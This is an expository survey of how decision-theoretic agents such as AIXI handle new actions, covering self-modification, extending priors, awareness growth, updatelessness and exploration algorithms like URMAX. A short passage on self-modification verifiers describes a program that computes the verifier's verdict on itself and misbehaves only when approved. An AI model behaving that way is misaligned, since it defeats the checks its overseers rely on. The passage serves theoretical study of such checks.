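A designer doesn't have to foresee each useful program, because a simple rule can list them all. If the alphabet includes every program of up to 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits, it has more than 10<sup>24,000</sup> entries, and nobody has thought of most of them. Orseau and Ring allow the maximum length to grow over time. An agent can also reach long programs in stages. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a program of a certain form, which carries a description of itself, can change any part of its code and turn into any other program through a finite series of self-modifications.

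Even a list of all programs of every length does not include all policies. If every policy were available as part of some action, there would be at least as many actions as policies. But there are more policies than actions, even when both sets are infinite, because a policy assigns an action to every history and there are at least as many histories as actions. Everitt and colleagues therefore let the agent choose only policies that have names. In their proof, they add a name for an optimal policy to make sure it has one, and they note that this changes the set of actions, but the agent itself has no action that adds a name.

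A real agent would also be unable to evaluate most of the list. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, consider agents that approve a change only if they can prove that it meets some standard. Such an agent can't approve even obviously good changes if its rules for reasoning about its successors are too weak, but if the rules are too powerful, they become inconsistent and it may approve obviously bad ones. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves an impossibility result about verifiers that decide whether one program may replace another. The proof uses programs whose behaviour can depend on their own description. Such a program could calculate the verifier's verdict on itself and misbehave only if the verdict was favourable.

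There are also statistical reasons to limit the list. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) studies agents whose self-modifications change the set of hypotheses they can learn. Standard learning theory guarantees that, with enough data, a learner will probably make few errors, whatever process generates the data. This guarantee still holds under self-modification if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the hypotheses the agent can reach. Capacity measures how many different patterns the hypotheses can fit. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that without such a limit, an agent may stop generalising from a finite number of corrections.

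None of these programs can replace the executor, which has the sets of actions, observations and programs built into it. If the agent with two buttons wrote a program that output "middle", the executor would treat this as invalid and perform the default action. In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, every policy on the list maps histories to the same set $\mathcal{A}$, so switching policies can't enlarge that set. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard observes that Orseau and Ring's agent and Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine both run on "unalterable" hardware. The Gödel machine rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Orseau and Ring themselves criticise models that place an agent's computation outside its environment in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012).

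More recent models also keep something fixed. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) writes the state of an agent after $k$ steps as $(M, C_k)$, in which only $C_k$ changes. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) considers programs that can consult an oracle, an outside source of answers they might be unable to compute themselves. However often such an agent revises itself, it can solve only problems that a single unchanging program with the same oracle could solve. Revision can still make it much faster, for instance by storing answers in a table. Solving problems beyond this limit would require a different oracle, which the agent cannot get by rewriting its code. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues more generally that every modification depends on something outside the operation that carries it out.

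A designer could add hardware changes to the alphabet, such as "install the faster processor" or "attach a third arm". But there is no list of physical devices comparable to the list of programs, which are all strings of bits. For example, the circuits in Bird and Layzell's experiment used a soldering iron that nobody had counted as a component. The designer could instead connect the agent to a 3D printer and list every file that the printer accepts, but this would cover only what that printer can make, and the agent would still need a way to control the results. If its machine has a spare port, and the alphabet already includes the signals that the port can send, the agent could print an arm, plug it in and learn to move it. Without such a port, the agent could operate the arm only through the two buttons it already has.

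## What would a prior need in order to allow for a new action?

Suppose an engineer connects a middle button for the agent that has had only a left and a right one. It is easy to make the maximisation range over three symbols, but extending the prior is harder because its existing environments are defined only for left and right.

### From 64 environments to 4,096

Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at each of two steps, and the only percepts are a coin and nothing. Suppose every environment is also deterministic, so it gives one percept for each string of presses. There are two strings of one press and four strings of two. An environment is then a table with six entries, each either "coin" or "nothing", and there are $2^6 = 64$ such tables.

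With three buttons there are three strings of one press and nine strings of two, so each table has twelve entries and there are $2^{12}$ = 4,096 possible tables. Six of the entries are for strings that include the middle button. Each old table leaves these six blank, so there are $2^6 = 64$ ways to complete it. Over three steps, the number of extensions of each old environment rises to about 34 million.

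The old prior consists of 64 weights, and the new one needs 4,096. The engineer might decide that the weights of each old environment's extensions should add up to its old weight. This still leaves 63 free choices for each old environment, or 4,032 in total, and the old prior provides no basis for making any of them.

These choices can determine what the agent does. Suppose each button either works, which means it always gives a coin, or never gives one. The agent assigns probability 0.5 to the left button working and 0.4 to the right button working, and treats the two as independent. The table compares three ways of extending this prior to the middle button. Each of the last three columns shows how much of a row's weight goes to the extension in which the middle button works.

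| Left | Right | Old weight | Middle copies right | Middle does the opposite of right | Middle is independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Coin | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Coin | Nothing | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | Coin | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Nothing | Nothing | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Chance that middle works | | | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

All three extensions agree with the old prior about the left and right buttons. But the best first press is left under the first extension, middle under the second, and either of those under the third. If the agent presses right and gets nothing, it becomes certain under the first extension that the middle button is useless, and under the second that it works.

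### A rule for newly discovered acts

Economists have studied the same problem for human decision makers. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) define a state of the world as a map that assigns a consequence to every act a person could choose. With two acts and two consequences there are four states, one for each row of the table. Adding a third act makes eight, because each old state splits in two, one for each consequence the new act could have. Their examples of new acts include the first artificial nuclear chain reaction and the invention of sound recording.

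A new consequence adds states outside the old ones, whereas a new act only divides the old states into more detailed ones. If the two buttons can also give a banknote, there are nine states, four of which are old. Some probability then has to move from the old states to the five new ones.

Karni and Vierø derive a rule for both cases from assumptions about preferences. They assume that a person who becomes aware of a new act still ranks lotteries with known odds as before. They also assume that if two bets differ only on certain old states, the person ranks them the same way after those states have split. Let $\pi$ be the old probabilities, $\pi'$ the new ones, and $E(s)$ the set of new states that extend the old state $s$. Then for any two old states with positive probability,

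$$\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi(s')}=\frac{\pi'(E(s))}{\pi'(E(s'))}$$

The relative likelihood of the old states stays the same. After the agent discovers a new act, the sets $E(s)$ together cover all the new states, so each set must have the same probability as the old state it came from. All three extensions in the table satisfy this rule.

The rule doesn't specify how to divide the probability within each set, which is what the agent needs to know about its new button. Karni and Vierø answer that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't explain where a prior comes from either. In their approach, one can find the missing probabilities by observing how a person chooses among bets in the enlarged world. This works for someone who already has preferences about the new button, but it doesn't help an engineer building AIXI, because AIXI has no preferences about the button until someone gives it a prior.

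Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, show what extra information would settle the division. They assume that the person learns the overall probability $\delta$ that the new act has a certain consequence. If the results of different acts are independent, each old state $s$ passes on the fraction $\delta$ of its probability to the extension with that consequence. Otherwise one also needs the correlation $\rho$ between the new act's having that consequence and the old state:

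$$\pi'(s\text{ and the consequence})=\delta\,\pi(s)+\rho\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)\,\pi(s)(1-\pi(s))}$$

For the first row of the table, with $\delta = 0.5$, this gives $0.1 + 0.2\rho$. The result can range from 0 to 0.2, depending on the correlation.

Independence is plausible only for some acts. In an example from Chakravarty and colleagues, the risk that fracking pollutes groundwater has little to do with the risk that imported liquefied gas catches fire. The risks of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex are related, because both depend on how common the virus is. The effects of buttons on the same machine are probably related too. An agent that assumed independence would learn nothing about the middle button by pressing the others, even if the same motor drove all three.

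### Should the old ratios survive?

Some philosophers reject even what Karni and Vierø's rule does fix. Mahtani's *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2020) gives two examples that look alike but call for different treatment. In the first, you are staying with Bob, who shares a flat with his landlord, and you hear somebody singing in the shower. You think Bob and the landlord are equally likely to be the singer. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. Bob and the landlord should remain as likely as each other, so the probability that the singer is a tenant should rise.

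In the second example, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you think the tails side always shows a lion. You then realise that some coins have Stonehenge there instead. Heads and tails should remain equally likely, so the lion becomes less likely than heads. In both examples you start with two possibilities at 0.5 each and discover that one of them comes in two versions. Mahtani concludes that no formal rule based only on the old probabilities can give the right answer in both.

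The same difficulty can arise with buttons. Suppose the agent is certain that exactly one of its buttons works, and gives left and right a probability of 0.5 each. Then the engineer connects the middle button. If the machine's builder chose the working button at random from all three, each should now have a probability of one third. If the builder tossed a coin to choose between left and right, and added the middle button later as a dummy, left and right should stay at 0.5.

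Karni and Vierø's rule for new acts gives 0.5 in both cases. The old prior gave no probability to the state in which both left and right fail, so the extensions of that state get none either, and the middle button can't be the one that works. Their theory also covers discovering that a state once ruled out is possible. Treating the middle button as both kinds of discovery at once would allow one third for each button, but the theory doesn't specify when to do this.

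Mahtani argues that people often have attitudes to possibilities that have never crossed their minds. For example, a guest on a first visit to a large shared flat would hardly be surprised to meet another tenant, whereas an old friend of the household would be astonished. These attitudes affect how a person's beliefs should change, but the person's stated probabilities don't show them.

AIXI's hypotheses, viewed as programs, can contain information about actions the agent doesn't yet have. Suppose an agent can press only the left and right buttons on a panel. A program may produce the percepts for those actions by simulating the entire panel, including a middle button that nobody presses. Two such programs can produce the same percepts for every history of old actions but simulate different effects for the middle button. An engineer could use this information to extend the prior, but it is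 missing from a table that lists only the percepts for the old actions. Even the program doesn't specify which part of its simulation the new action symbol should control.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, object that a new distinction can be evidence about old questions. Suppose you are wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, and you realise that the difficulty of its language will affect how much you enjoy it. The cinema's owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy language, and you associate easy language with thrillers. A thriller now seems more likely relative to a comedy than before. This is a problem for the rule about new acts in particular, because the new distinction splits every old possibility into an easy and a difficult version, just as a new act splits every old state. Steele and Stefánsson allow that the rule may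 hold within Karni and Vierø's more restricted model, but deny that rationality requires it in general.

A defender can divide the film example into two stages: becoming aware of the new distinction while keeping the old ratios intact, and then learning something from it. Steele and Stefánsson find the second stage contrived, since nothing new has happened to learn from. The division is more natural for AIXI. If a notice on the screen announces a new button marked "refund", the notice is a percept, and the old prior already determines how it should affect the agent's opinion of the left and right buttons, perhaps because machines with refund buttons tend to break down. The engineer can update on the notice first and extend the prior afterwards.

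Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, adds a case in which the old possibilities split unevenly. You are equally unsure whether a friend is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and then learn that there are two kinds of liberal. You might reasonably give each of the four positions a probability of one quarter, which makes "liberal" twice as likely as "conservative". This problem doesn't arise in the count of deterministic environments, because every old environment has exactly 64 extensions, but it does arise once some extensions are impossible. For example, if at most one button works, the old possibilities are "left", "right" and "neither", and connecting the middle button splits only "neither".

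### Building the prior again

Pettigrew also describes a view on which no rule needs to connect the old beliefs with the new ones, because only one set of probabilities is reasonable for a person at any time, whatever they believed before. AIXI's prior likewise comes from a recipe that doesn't depend on earlier beliefs. The engineer could therefore discard the old mixture, build a universal mixture for three buttons, and update it on the history so far.

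This procedure roughly preserves the old weights. A program for a two-button environment becomes a program for a three-button environment with a few extra lines, such as "the middle button never gives anything". Conversely, any three-button environment becomes a two-button one if the agent never presses the middle button. The total weight of an environment's extensions therefore equals its old weight up to a constant factor, which depends on the universal machine but not on the environment. Two environments that had equal weights may now differ by that factor, so the procedure satisfies Karni and Vierø's rule only approximately. The factor could have a large effect, as the dogmatic priors of Leike and Hutter show.

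The universal mixture also divides the weight within each old environment, and it doesn't treat the buttons as independent. Suppose left and right have both given coins on even steps and nothing on odd steps. "Every button works on even steps" is a shorter rule than one with an exception for the middle button, so the agent will expect the middle button to follow the pattern. This is a sensible way to generalise, but it depends on the preference for short programs that AIXI relies on everywhere else.

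So a prior for the larger alphabet is available, but AIXI doesn't build it. Its formula contains one alphabet and one mixture, and has no step that replaces them.

### One prior for everything

de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that a standard Bayesian prior never needs replacing. Suppose somebody has received a wrapped book and thinks it may be a novel or a collection of poems. They have never heard of short stories. On de Canson's account, their prior already gives some probability to "neither a novel nor poems". When they learn about short stories, this catch-all splits into "short stories" and "something else again". The range of possibilities is the same as before, and the person has become better at telling them apart.

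Critics say that nobody can reasonably assign a probability to a catch-all, because nobody knows what it contains. De Canson replies that one can know quite a lot about it. If the friend who gave the book loves experimental literature, "something else" may be the best guess. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed may have good reason to expect that nobody has yet thought of the true theory. Conversely, people often struggle to assign probabilities to possibilities they understand well.

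This is a good defence of catch-alls about beliefs, but it is harder to apply to AIXI's actions. Among the 64 two-button environments, "none of the first 63" means the 64th, which also covers only left and right, so no catch-all within this set specifies what happens if the agent presses the middle button. An agent whose prior ranged over complete descriptions of the world, including its own actions, could have the catch-all "I do something other than press left or right", but it couldn't carry it out. To choose the middle button, the agent needs a symbol that sends the right signal, and splitting a proposition in its prior doesn't create one.

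Karni and Vierø (2016) later modeled people who expect to make discoveries they can't yet imagine. Their model covers unknown consequences, assigning them a probability and a utility. Such a person can be cautious or optimistic about what a known act will bring. An unknown act would raise the further question of how to perform it.

### Symbols that do nothing yet

The designer can avoid the whole problem by putting the middle symbol in the alphabet before there is a middle button. The symbol is inactive until the engineer attaches a wire, so outputting it does nothing before then. Every environment in the prior has to define what happens when the agent outputs it.

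*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) requires the agent's alphabet to be finite, but doesn't require every symbol to have an effect at the start. The mixture therefore contains, for any step $T$, environments in which the middle symbol does nothing before $T$ and gives a coin at every step from $T$ on. Specifying $T$ takes a few extra bits, which lowers the weight of these environments but never to zero. In other environments, the symbol starts working after a lamp comes on, or after the agent persuades an engineer to attach the wire.

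In Karni and Vierø's terms, the agent then discovers a new link between a known act and a known consequence. Their theory needs a special rule for links that a person had given zero probability. AIXI can use ordinary Bayesian updating because it gives every computable link a positive weight.

Suppose the left button gives a coin half the time, and a lamp comes on beside the middle one. The agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the middle button now gives a coin at every press, and a 90% chance that it is still dead. With $N$ steps left, it can try the middle button once and go back to the left one if nothing happens. This is better than staying with the left button if

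$$0.1N+0.9\times 0.5\,(N-1)>0.5N$$

which holds when at least ten steps remain. An agent without the middle symbol could see the same lamp and draw the same conclusions about the wiring, but it couldn't make this comparison.

Without the lamp, the agent could easily fail to notice when an inactive symbol becomes active. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that gives up on an action before the action starts to yield reward. That action is an inactive symbol without a lamp. A designer who adds inactive symbols should therefore also make sure that something the agent can perceive changes when one becomes active.

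Adding many inactive symbols need not add much work. In the binary recoding of Majeed and Hutter, an agent with a thousand spare symbols makes about ten binary choices for each action instead of one choice among all the symbols. The designer doesn't need to foresee what each symbol will do, but must build a machine that can send a separate signal for each one. Ten spare symbols are enough for ten later devices, but an eleventh would have to share a signal or go without one.

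### An infinite reserve

An infinite action alphabet would never run out of symbols for new actions, but the agent might then have no best action, as Hutter pointed out when he chose a finite set. Leike and Hutter's proof that an optimal policy exists also depends on a finite action set, so it doesn't apply to an infinite one.

The agent could settle for an action whose value is within some small amount of the upper limit. Such an action always exists if rewards are bounded, but finding it can be impossible for any algorithm, even with a finite alphabet. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* constructs a universal machine for which every policy close enough to AIXI's best value would solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether a given program ever stops. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that if there are infinitely many actions and rewards have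 no upper limit, an agent may make a rational decision at every step and still suffer a great loss in total.

The size of the infinite set also affects learning. *Adversarial Rewards in Universal Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2023) examines this in a simpler problem, where a learner repeatedly sees a situation, picks an action and receives a reward. If the actions can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, a single method can learn to do well whatever the rewards are, provided the situations satisfy a certain condition. No method can do this when there are too many actions to number, as with the positions of a continuous dial, even if the rule that determines the rewards never changes. Without an assumption that neighbouring positions give similar results, a learner that tries one position after another learns nothing about almost all the rest.

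Even if each percept listed the active symbols, AIXI would not compare only those symbols, because it treats the list as evidence. Its mixture includes environments in which the list is wrong and some unlisted symbol gives a higher reward, so the maximisation would still range over infinitely many symbols. To guarantee a best action, the designer would have to change the formula so that each "max" covers only the finite list in the latest percept.

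It is simpler to spell out the infinitely many actions with a finite alphabet. Suppose action number $n$ earns a reward of $1 - 1/n$ and takes $n$ key presses, and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%. Its value is then

$$0.9^n\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

which is highest for $n = 4$, at about 0.49. The delay makes long names unattractive, so there is now a best action. A single port that accepts strings of any length could serve any number of later devices in this way.

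### Plans made before the button

A new action is also a problem for an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance. With two buttons, two percepts and two steps, a deterministic policy has five entries, one for the first step and one for each of the four histories that can follow it, so there are $2^5 = 32$ policies. With three buttons, there are seven entries and $3^7 = 2{,}187$ policies. An agent that picked the best of the 32 has never compared it with a policy that uses the middle button, and the chosen policy has no entry for a history that includes a middle press.

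AIXI would normally lose nothing by choosing a plan in advance, because the plan that looks best at the start still looks best later, as long as AIXI's mixture and alphabet stay the same. Some theorists think agents should keep to such a plan even if breaking it would look better at the time. This is called updatelessness, and it can help the agent when others can predict what it will do. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, ask what an updateless agent should do when it becomes aware of something its plan left out.

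A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. Macé and colleagues note that the plan may then fail to specify an action, for instance if the agent learns that a planned action is impossible. If the agent discovers a new button, the plan usually still specifies an action, but it never includes pressing that button.

An open-minded agent works out the prior it should have had at the start, given what it is now aware of. It then follows the policy that is best under this prior, among those consistent with its past actions. In the example with the table, the agent originally plans to press left first, then right if left fails. Suppose left fails, and the engineer then connects the middle button. Under the old plan, the agent would press right, which is worth 0.4. Under the revised prior, pressing the middle button is worth 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, depending on which extension the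 agent thinks it should have started with.

Macé and colleagues don't say how to choose this extension. They treat the method for setting priors as an input to their theory and suggest that the agent could have general principles that apply to any state of awareness, such as giving more weight to simple hypotheses. A universal mixture rebuilt for each alphabet would fit this description, though they warn that such methods are often too hard to compute.

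Open-mindedness has a disadvantage when an opponent can predict the agent. Macé and colleagues show this with a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Alice's opponent predicts her policy perfectly. If she is sure to drive straight on, a normal opponent swerves, and she gets 0. If her policy is to swerve when the opponent drives straight on, a normal opponent drives straight on, and she gets −1. The opponent may instead be crazy and always drive straight on, in which case Alice gets −1 for swerving and −10 for crashing.

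Alice has never thought of the crazy opponent, so she plans to drive straight. Then she sees the other car coming, and the possibility occurs to her. If she decides that she should have given it a probability of 0.2 from the start, driving straight was worth 0.2 × (−10) = −2 and swerving was worth −1. An open-minded Alice now swerves. But a normal opponent can foresee this and drive straight to make her think of the crazy one, in which case she has lost 1 by being open-minded.

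The same numbers apply if Alice gains a new action instead of a new thought. Suppose her car has no steering wheel, she already gives the crazy opponent a probability of 0.2, and a mechanic fits a wheel just before the start. By her revised evaluation, she should swerve if the other car keeps coming. This saves her 9 points against a crazy opponent. A normal opponent would have given way to a car that couldn't turn, but now benefits from the wheel by driving straight on, which leaves Alice 1 point worse off.

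Macé and colleagues also define an agent that returns to its old plan whenever revising the plan would expose the agent to this kind of manipulation. No agent can always avoid being exploited and always follow the plan that its revised prior recommends. Macé and colleagues prefer the agent that follows the revised plan, because the one that returns to its old plan may drive into a crash it had good reason to expect.

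## How can an agent search for actions it does not know about?

An agent can search for new options itself, without waiting for an engineer to connect a new button. Someone who starts a video game without reading the instructions tries out keys to see what the character can do, and a mathematician who is stuck looks for a new kind of proof. Both suspect that they have options they haven't thought of. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) modelled this kind of search and worked out when it can succeed.

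### The explore action

Their model extends the Markov decision process, or MDP, a standard model in reinforcement learning. An MDP has a set of states and a set of actions, and the current state and action determine the probability of each next state and the reward. In the extended model, the agent at first knows only some of the actions and can perform only the ones it knows. It also has an action called "explore", which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal an action that the agent didn't know. Exploring can carry a penalty. In chess, for example, exploring means thinking, and a player who thinks without finding a good move has lost time on the clock.

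Halpern and colleagues distinguish potential actions from the few that are useful. In a video game, the potential actions might be all combinations of key presses, mouse movements and eye movements in front of a webcam, while the useful ones are those that noticeably affect the game. For the mathematician, every English text is potentially a proof. The model's action set contains only the useful actions, because the agent may not think of its options in terms of the larger set. For example, a new player may assume that the arrow keys are the only controls.

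The function $D(j,t)$ describes how hard the search is by giving the chance that the $t$-th try reveals a new action, if $j$ actions remain hidden and the first $t-1$ tries found nothing. Halpern and colleagues assume that this chance never falls when $j$ rises. How it changes with $t$ depends on the search. Someone feeling for the power button on a new phone has less surface left to check after each failure, so the chance rises. It stays constant for someone testing random combinations of keys. For someone looking for a proof, it may fall with every failed attempt.

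### When a search can fail forever

Suppose the best button an agent knows gives a coin half the time, and one hidden action gives a coin every time. Suppose also that the agent knows this action exists and how often it gives a coin, just as a mathematician can know the value of a proof without having the proof, and that exploring takes time but has no other downside.

Let $D(1,t)=1/(t+1)^2$. The chance that the first $T$ tries all fail is

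$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-\frac{1}{(t+1)^2}\right)=\left(\frac12\cdot\frac32\right)\left(\frac23\cdot\frac43\right)\cdots\left(\frac{T}{T+1}\cdot\frac{T+2}{T+1}\right)=\frac{T+2}{2(T+1)}$$

Everything cancels except the first and last factors. The result is always greater than 1/2, so the action stays hidden forever with probability 1/2. No algorithm can therefore have an expected average above 0.75 coins per step, although an agent that knew the action would average 1.

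If $D(1,t)=1/(t+1)$ instead, each factor is $t/(t+1)$, and the chance that $T$ tries all fail is $1/(T+1)$. This tends to zero, and 99 tries reduce it to 1%. The table compares these two searches with two others. The search in the third row uses a $D(1,t)$ that makes the chance of failure exactly $1/(1+\ln(T+1))$.

| Chance of success on try $t$ | Still hidden after 10 tries | After 100 | After 1,000 | Forever |
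|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/(t+1)^2$ | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% | 50% |
| $1/(t+1)$ | 9% | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Roughly $1/(t\ln t)$ for large $t$ | 29% | 18% | 13% | 0 |
| Always 0.01 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |

Whether a search eventually succeeds depends on the sum of the chances, $D(1,1)+D(1,2)+\dots$ Because $1-x$ is never greater than $e^{-x}$, the chance that $T$ tries all fail is at most

$$e^{-(D(1,1)+\dots+D(1,T))}$$

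If the sum grows without limit, the chance of failure tends to zero. If the sum has a finite value $S$ and no single chance exceeds some $c<1$, Halpern and colleagues show that the chance of failure never drops below $(1-c)^{S/c}$. For chances of $1/(t+1)^2$, $c$ is 1/4 and $S$ is about 0.645, so this lower bound and the upper bound $e^{-S}$ put the chance of permanent failure, which is exactly 0.5, between 0.476 and 0.525.

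Their main results depend on whether the sum is finite. If it is, and $D(1,t)$ is below 1 for every $t$, no algorithm can guarantee nearly optimal rewards whenever a hidden action might beat everything the agent knows. This holds even if the agent knows how many actions are hidden, what all its known actions do and the highest possible reward. (If there is only one state, the condition concerns $D(j,t)$, where $j$ is the number of hidden actions.) If the sum is infinite, an algorithm can learn to earn nearly optimal rewards with a probability as close to 1 as one likes.

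That may still take far too long. Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020), in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, state the exact condition for learning in polynomial time, which means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of quantities such as the number of states, the number of actions and the required reliability. This is possible if and only if there are constants $m_1>0$ and $m_2$ such that, for every $T$,

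$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}D(1,t)\ \ge\ m_1\ln T+m_2$$

The search with $D(1,t)=1/(t+1)$ meets this condition. It needs 99 tries to reduce the chance of failure to 1%, and 199 to reduce it to 0.5%. In the third row of the table, the sum grows only like the logarithm of a logarithm. That search is also certain to succeed eventually, but it needs about 10<sup>43</sup> tries to reduce the chance of failure to 1%, and about 10<sup>86</sup> to reduce it to 0.5%.

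### An algorithm that knows when to stop

Halpern and colleagues' algorithm, URMAX, learns nearly optimal behaviour whenever the sum is infinite. It extends RMAX, an earlier algorithm by Brafman and Tennenholtz that explores by being optimistic. RMAX assumes that any action it hasn't tested enough leads to the highest possible reward forever. An agent that plans on this assumption either earns nearly as much as possible or soon tests something new. URMAX works as follows:

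1. Guess the number of states, the number of actions, the highest reward, and how long a good policy needs to reach its average reward. The guesses start low.
2. Assume that every action in every state, including "explore", leads to the highest reward forever. Follow the best plan under this assumption.
3. After trying an ordinary action $K_1$ times in a state, replace the assumption about it with the observed frequencies and rewards, and plan again.
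4. After exploring $K_0$ times in a state, set the reward for exploring there to minus infinity, so that the plan never includes it again.
5. If there turn out to be more states, more actions or a higher reward than guessed, start again with larger guesses.
6. Otherwise, follow the finished plan for a long time, then raise every guess by one and repeat.

The algorithm keeps raising its guesses forever because it has no way to determine when they are high enough. Because the periods in step 6 are long, the reward lost while testing new guesses does not lower the average reward.

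The number $K_0$ determines how long the agent keeps looking for hidden actions in one state. It is the smallest number of tries for which

$$\sum_{t=1}^{K_0}D(1,t)\ \ge\ \ln\frac{4N}{\delta}$$

where $N$ is the guessed number of states and $\delta$ is the chance of failure that the designer accepts overall. With one state and $\delta=0.04$, the sum has to reach $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. If the chance is always 0.01, this takes 461 tries. If it is $1/(t+1)$, it takes 152, after which the chance of having missed a single hidden action is 1/153. If it is $1/(t+1)^2$, the sum never gets past 0.65, and no number of tries is enough.

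URMAX doesn't require the number of hidden actions, because it plans for the hardest case, in which only one remains. This works only if having more hidden actions doesn't make it harder to find one. Halpern and colleagues give a counterexample in which $D(j,t)=1/(t+j)$, so the chance that $t$ tries all fail is $j/(t+j)$. An agent that knows there are at most 100 hidden actions can stop after 9,900 failures, with at most a 1% chance of having missed one. Without such a limit, failures are weak evidence that no actions remain hidden. For example, if 900 actions were hidden, the first 100 tries would all fail with 90% probability.

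### A robot that learns to walk

Rong and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated humanoid robot with twenty joints. The robot started in the middle of a round arena with a radius of five metres and had to reach the edge. Its reward was the distance it gained from the centre.

An action was a sequence of four postures, each lasting about an eighth of a second. At the finer of two settings, each of six leg and ankle joints could take three positions. That gives $3^6=729$ postures and $729^4$, or about 282 billion, potential actions. An action counted as useful if it moved the robot without making it fall. The robot began with a single programmed action, which returned it to a sitting position.

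The researchers ran three versions of URMAX for 24 hours each. Two explored by brute force, testing potential actions at random. In the third, a human expert gave hints beforehand: a sequence of leg movements that resembles walking, an action for standing up, and the advice that the mirror image of a useful action is probably useful too. This version also allowed ten positions for the ankles, because the expert knew that small differences in ankle position determine whether the robot falls.

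| | Positions per leg joint | Useful actions found | Best average progress per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force, coarse | 2 | 131 | 4.3 cm |
| Brute force, fine | 3 | 89 | 6.8 cm |
| Expert hints | 2, but 10 for the ankles | 180 | 8.4 cm |

The robot found more than fifteen ways of reaching the edge without falling, and the best of them was walking backwards. Its top speed was 0.084 metres per second, about a quarter of the best known speed for this model of robot. In a comparison run that used random sequences of actions, the robot never got further than 34 centimetres. Another comparison run, which searched for useful actions and only repeated each one, found a single slow gait. Each version was run only once, so the differences between them could partly be luck, but the robot clearly learned to walk from very little information about its body.

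The experiment also shows that learning in polynomial time can still be impractically slow. Random testing has a constant chance of success, so it meets the condition for polynomial-time learning. But if only one of the 282 billion potential actions were useful, a robot that tested a thousand of them per second would need about nine years on average to find it. Rong and colleagues prove that if a teacher's help keeps the chance of finding a remaining useful action above some fixed level, the learning time depends on the number of useful actions instead of the number of potential ones. Bad hints, however, made the robot do worse than brute force.

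### Hearing about an action from someone else

*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) describes an agent that learns of new actions through conversation with an expert. In one simulation, a robot has to fetch coffee and gets wet if it goes out in the rain without an umbrella. At first it knows only how to move and tracks only whether its owner has coffee. The expert knows the whole problem and watches the robot. When the robot has done badly for long enough, the expert names a better action, which may be new to the robot.

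Innes and Lascarides proved that, under certain conditions, the agent's average loss eventually falls to a level the expert tolerates, but it may not fall any further. A very tolerant expert never mentioned the umbrella, because the robot was already doing well enough without it.

When this robot hears of a new action, it gives the action a standard prior and keeps what it has learned about the others. *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2019) aims to use experience with old actions to help with new ones. It assumes that actions can be arranged in a space where neighbours have similar effects. One part of the agent chooses a point in this space, which represents the kind of effect it wants, and another part picks an available action to match. The agent trains the second part without rewards, by looking at the situations before and after a step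 and guessing which action was taken. When new actions arrive, only the second part has to grow.

Chandak and colleagues tested this in a maze with 256 possible moves and in two simulated recommender systems, one with 1,498 video tutorials and the other with 1,843 software tools. The actions became available in five batches. The better version of the method did almost twice as well as both an agent that started afresh after each batch and one that added the new actions to its old policy. They do not expect the method to work when new actions have nothing in common with old ones, because it relies on the assumption about neighbours. That assumption serves the same purpose as a prior that links the middle button to the other two.

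Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning*, extended the idea to agents that can also lose actions. On a set of grid tasks, their agent scored 0.90 when its action set grew and 0.80 when it shrank, compared with 0.94 for an agent that could train on all the action sets throughout.

*Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo, 2026) uses a simpler method. Its agent keeps a table of the value of each action in each state, and a new action starts with a value of zero in every state. An agent that has stopped exploring will therefore ignore the new action wherever an old action already has a positive value. To prevent this, the method raises the rate of random choices back to its maximum when the action arrives. In a grid world where the agent gained the ability to jump after 300 rounds, it found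 a better route that used the jump, while an ordinary learner kept to its old route.

### Who supplies the hidden actions?

All these methods need somebody to supply the new actions. In the model of Halpern and colleagues, the modeller lists the hidden actions and what they do, and "explore" reveals entries from this list. The agent in this model becomes able to perform an action when it discovers it, but in reality these can be separate steps. For example, an agent may read about the middle button long before anybody connects it.

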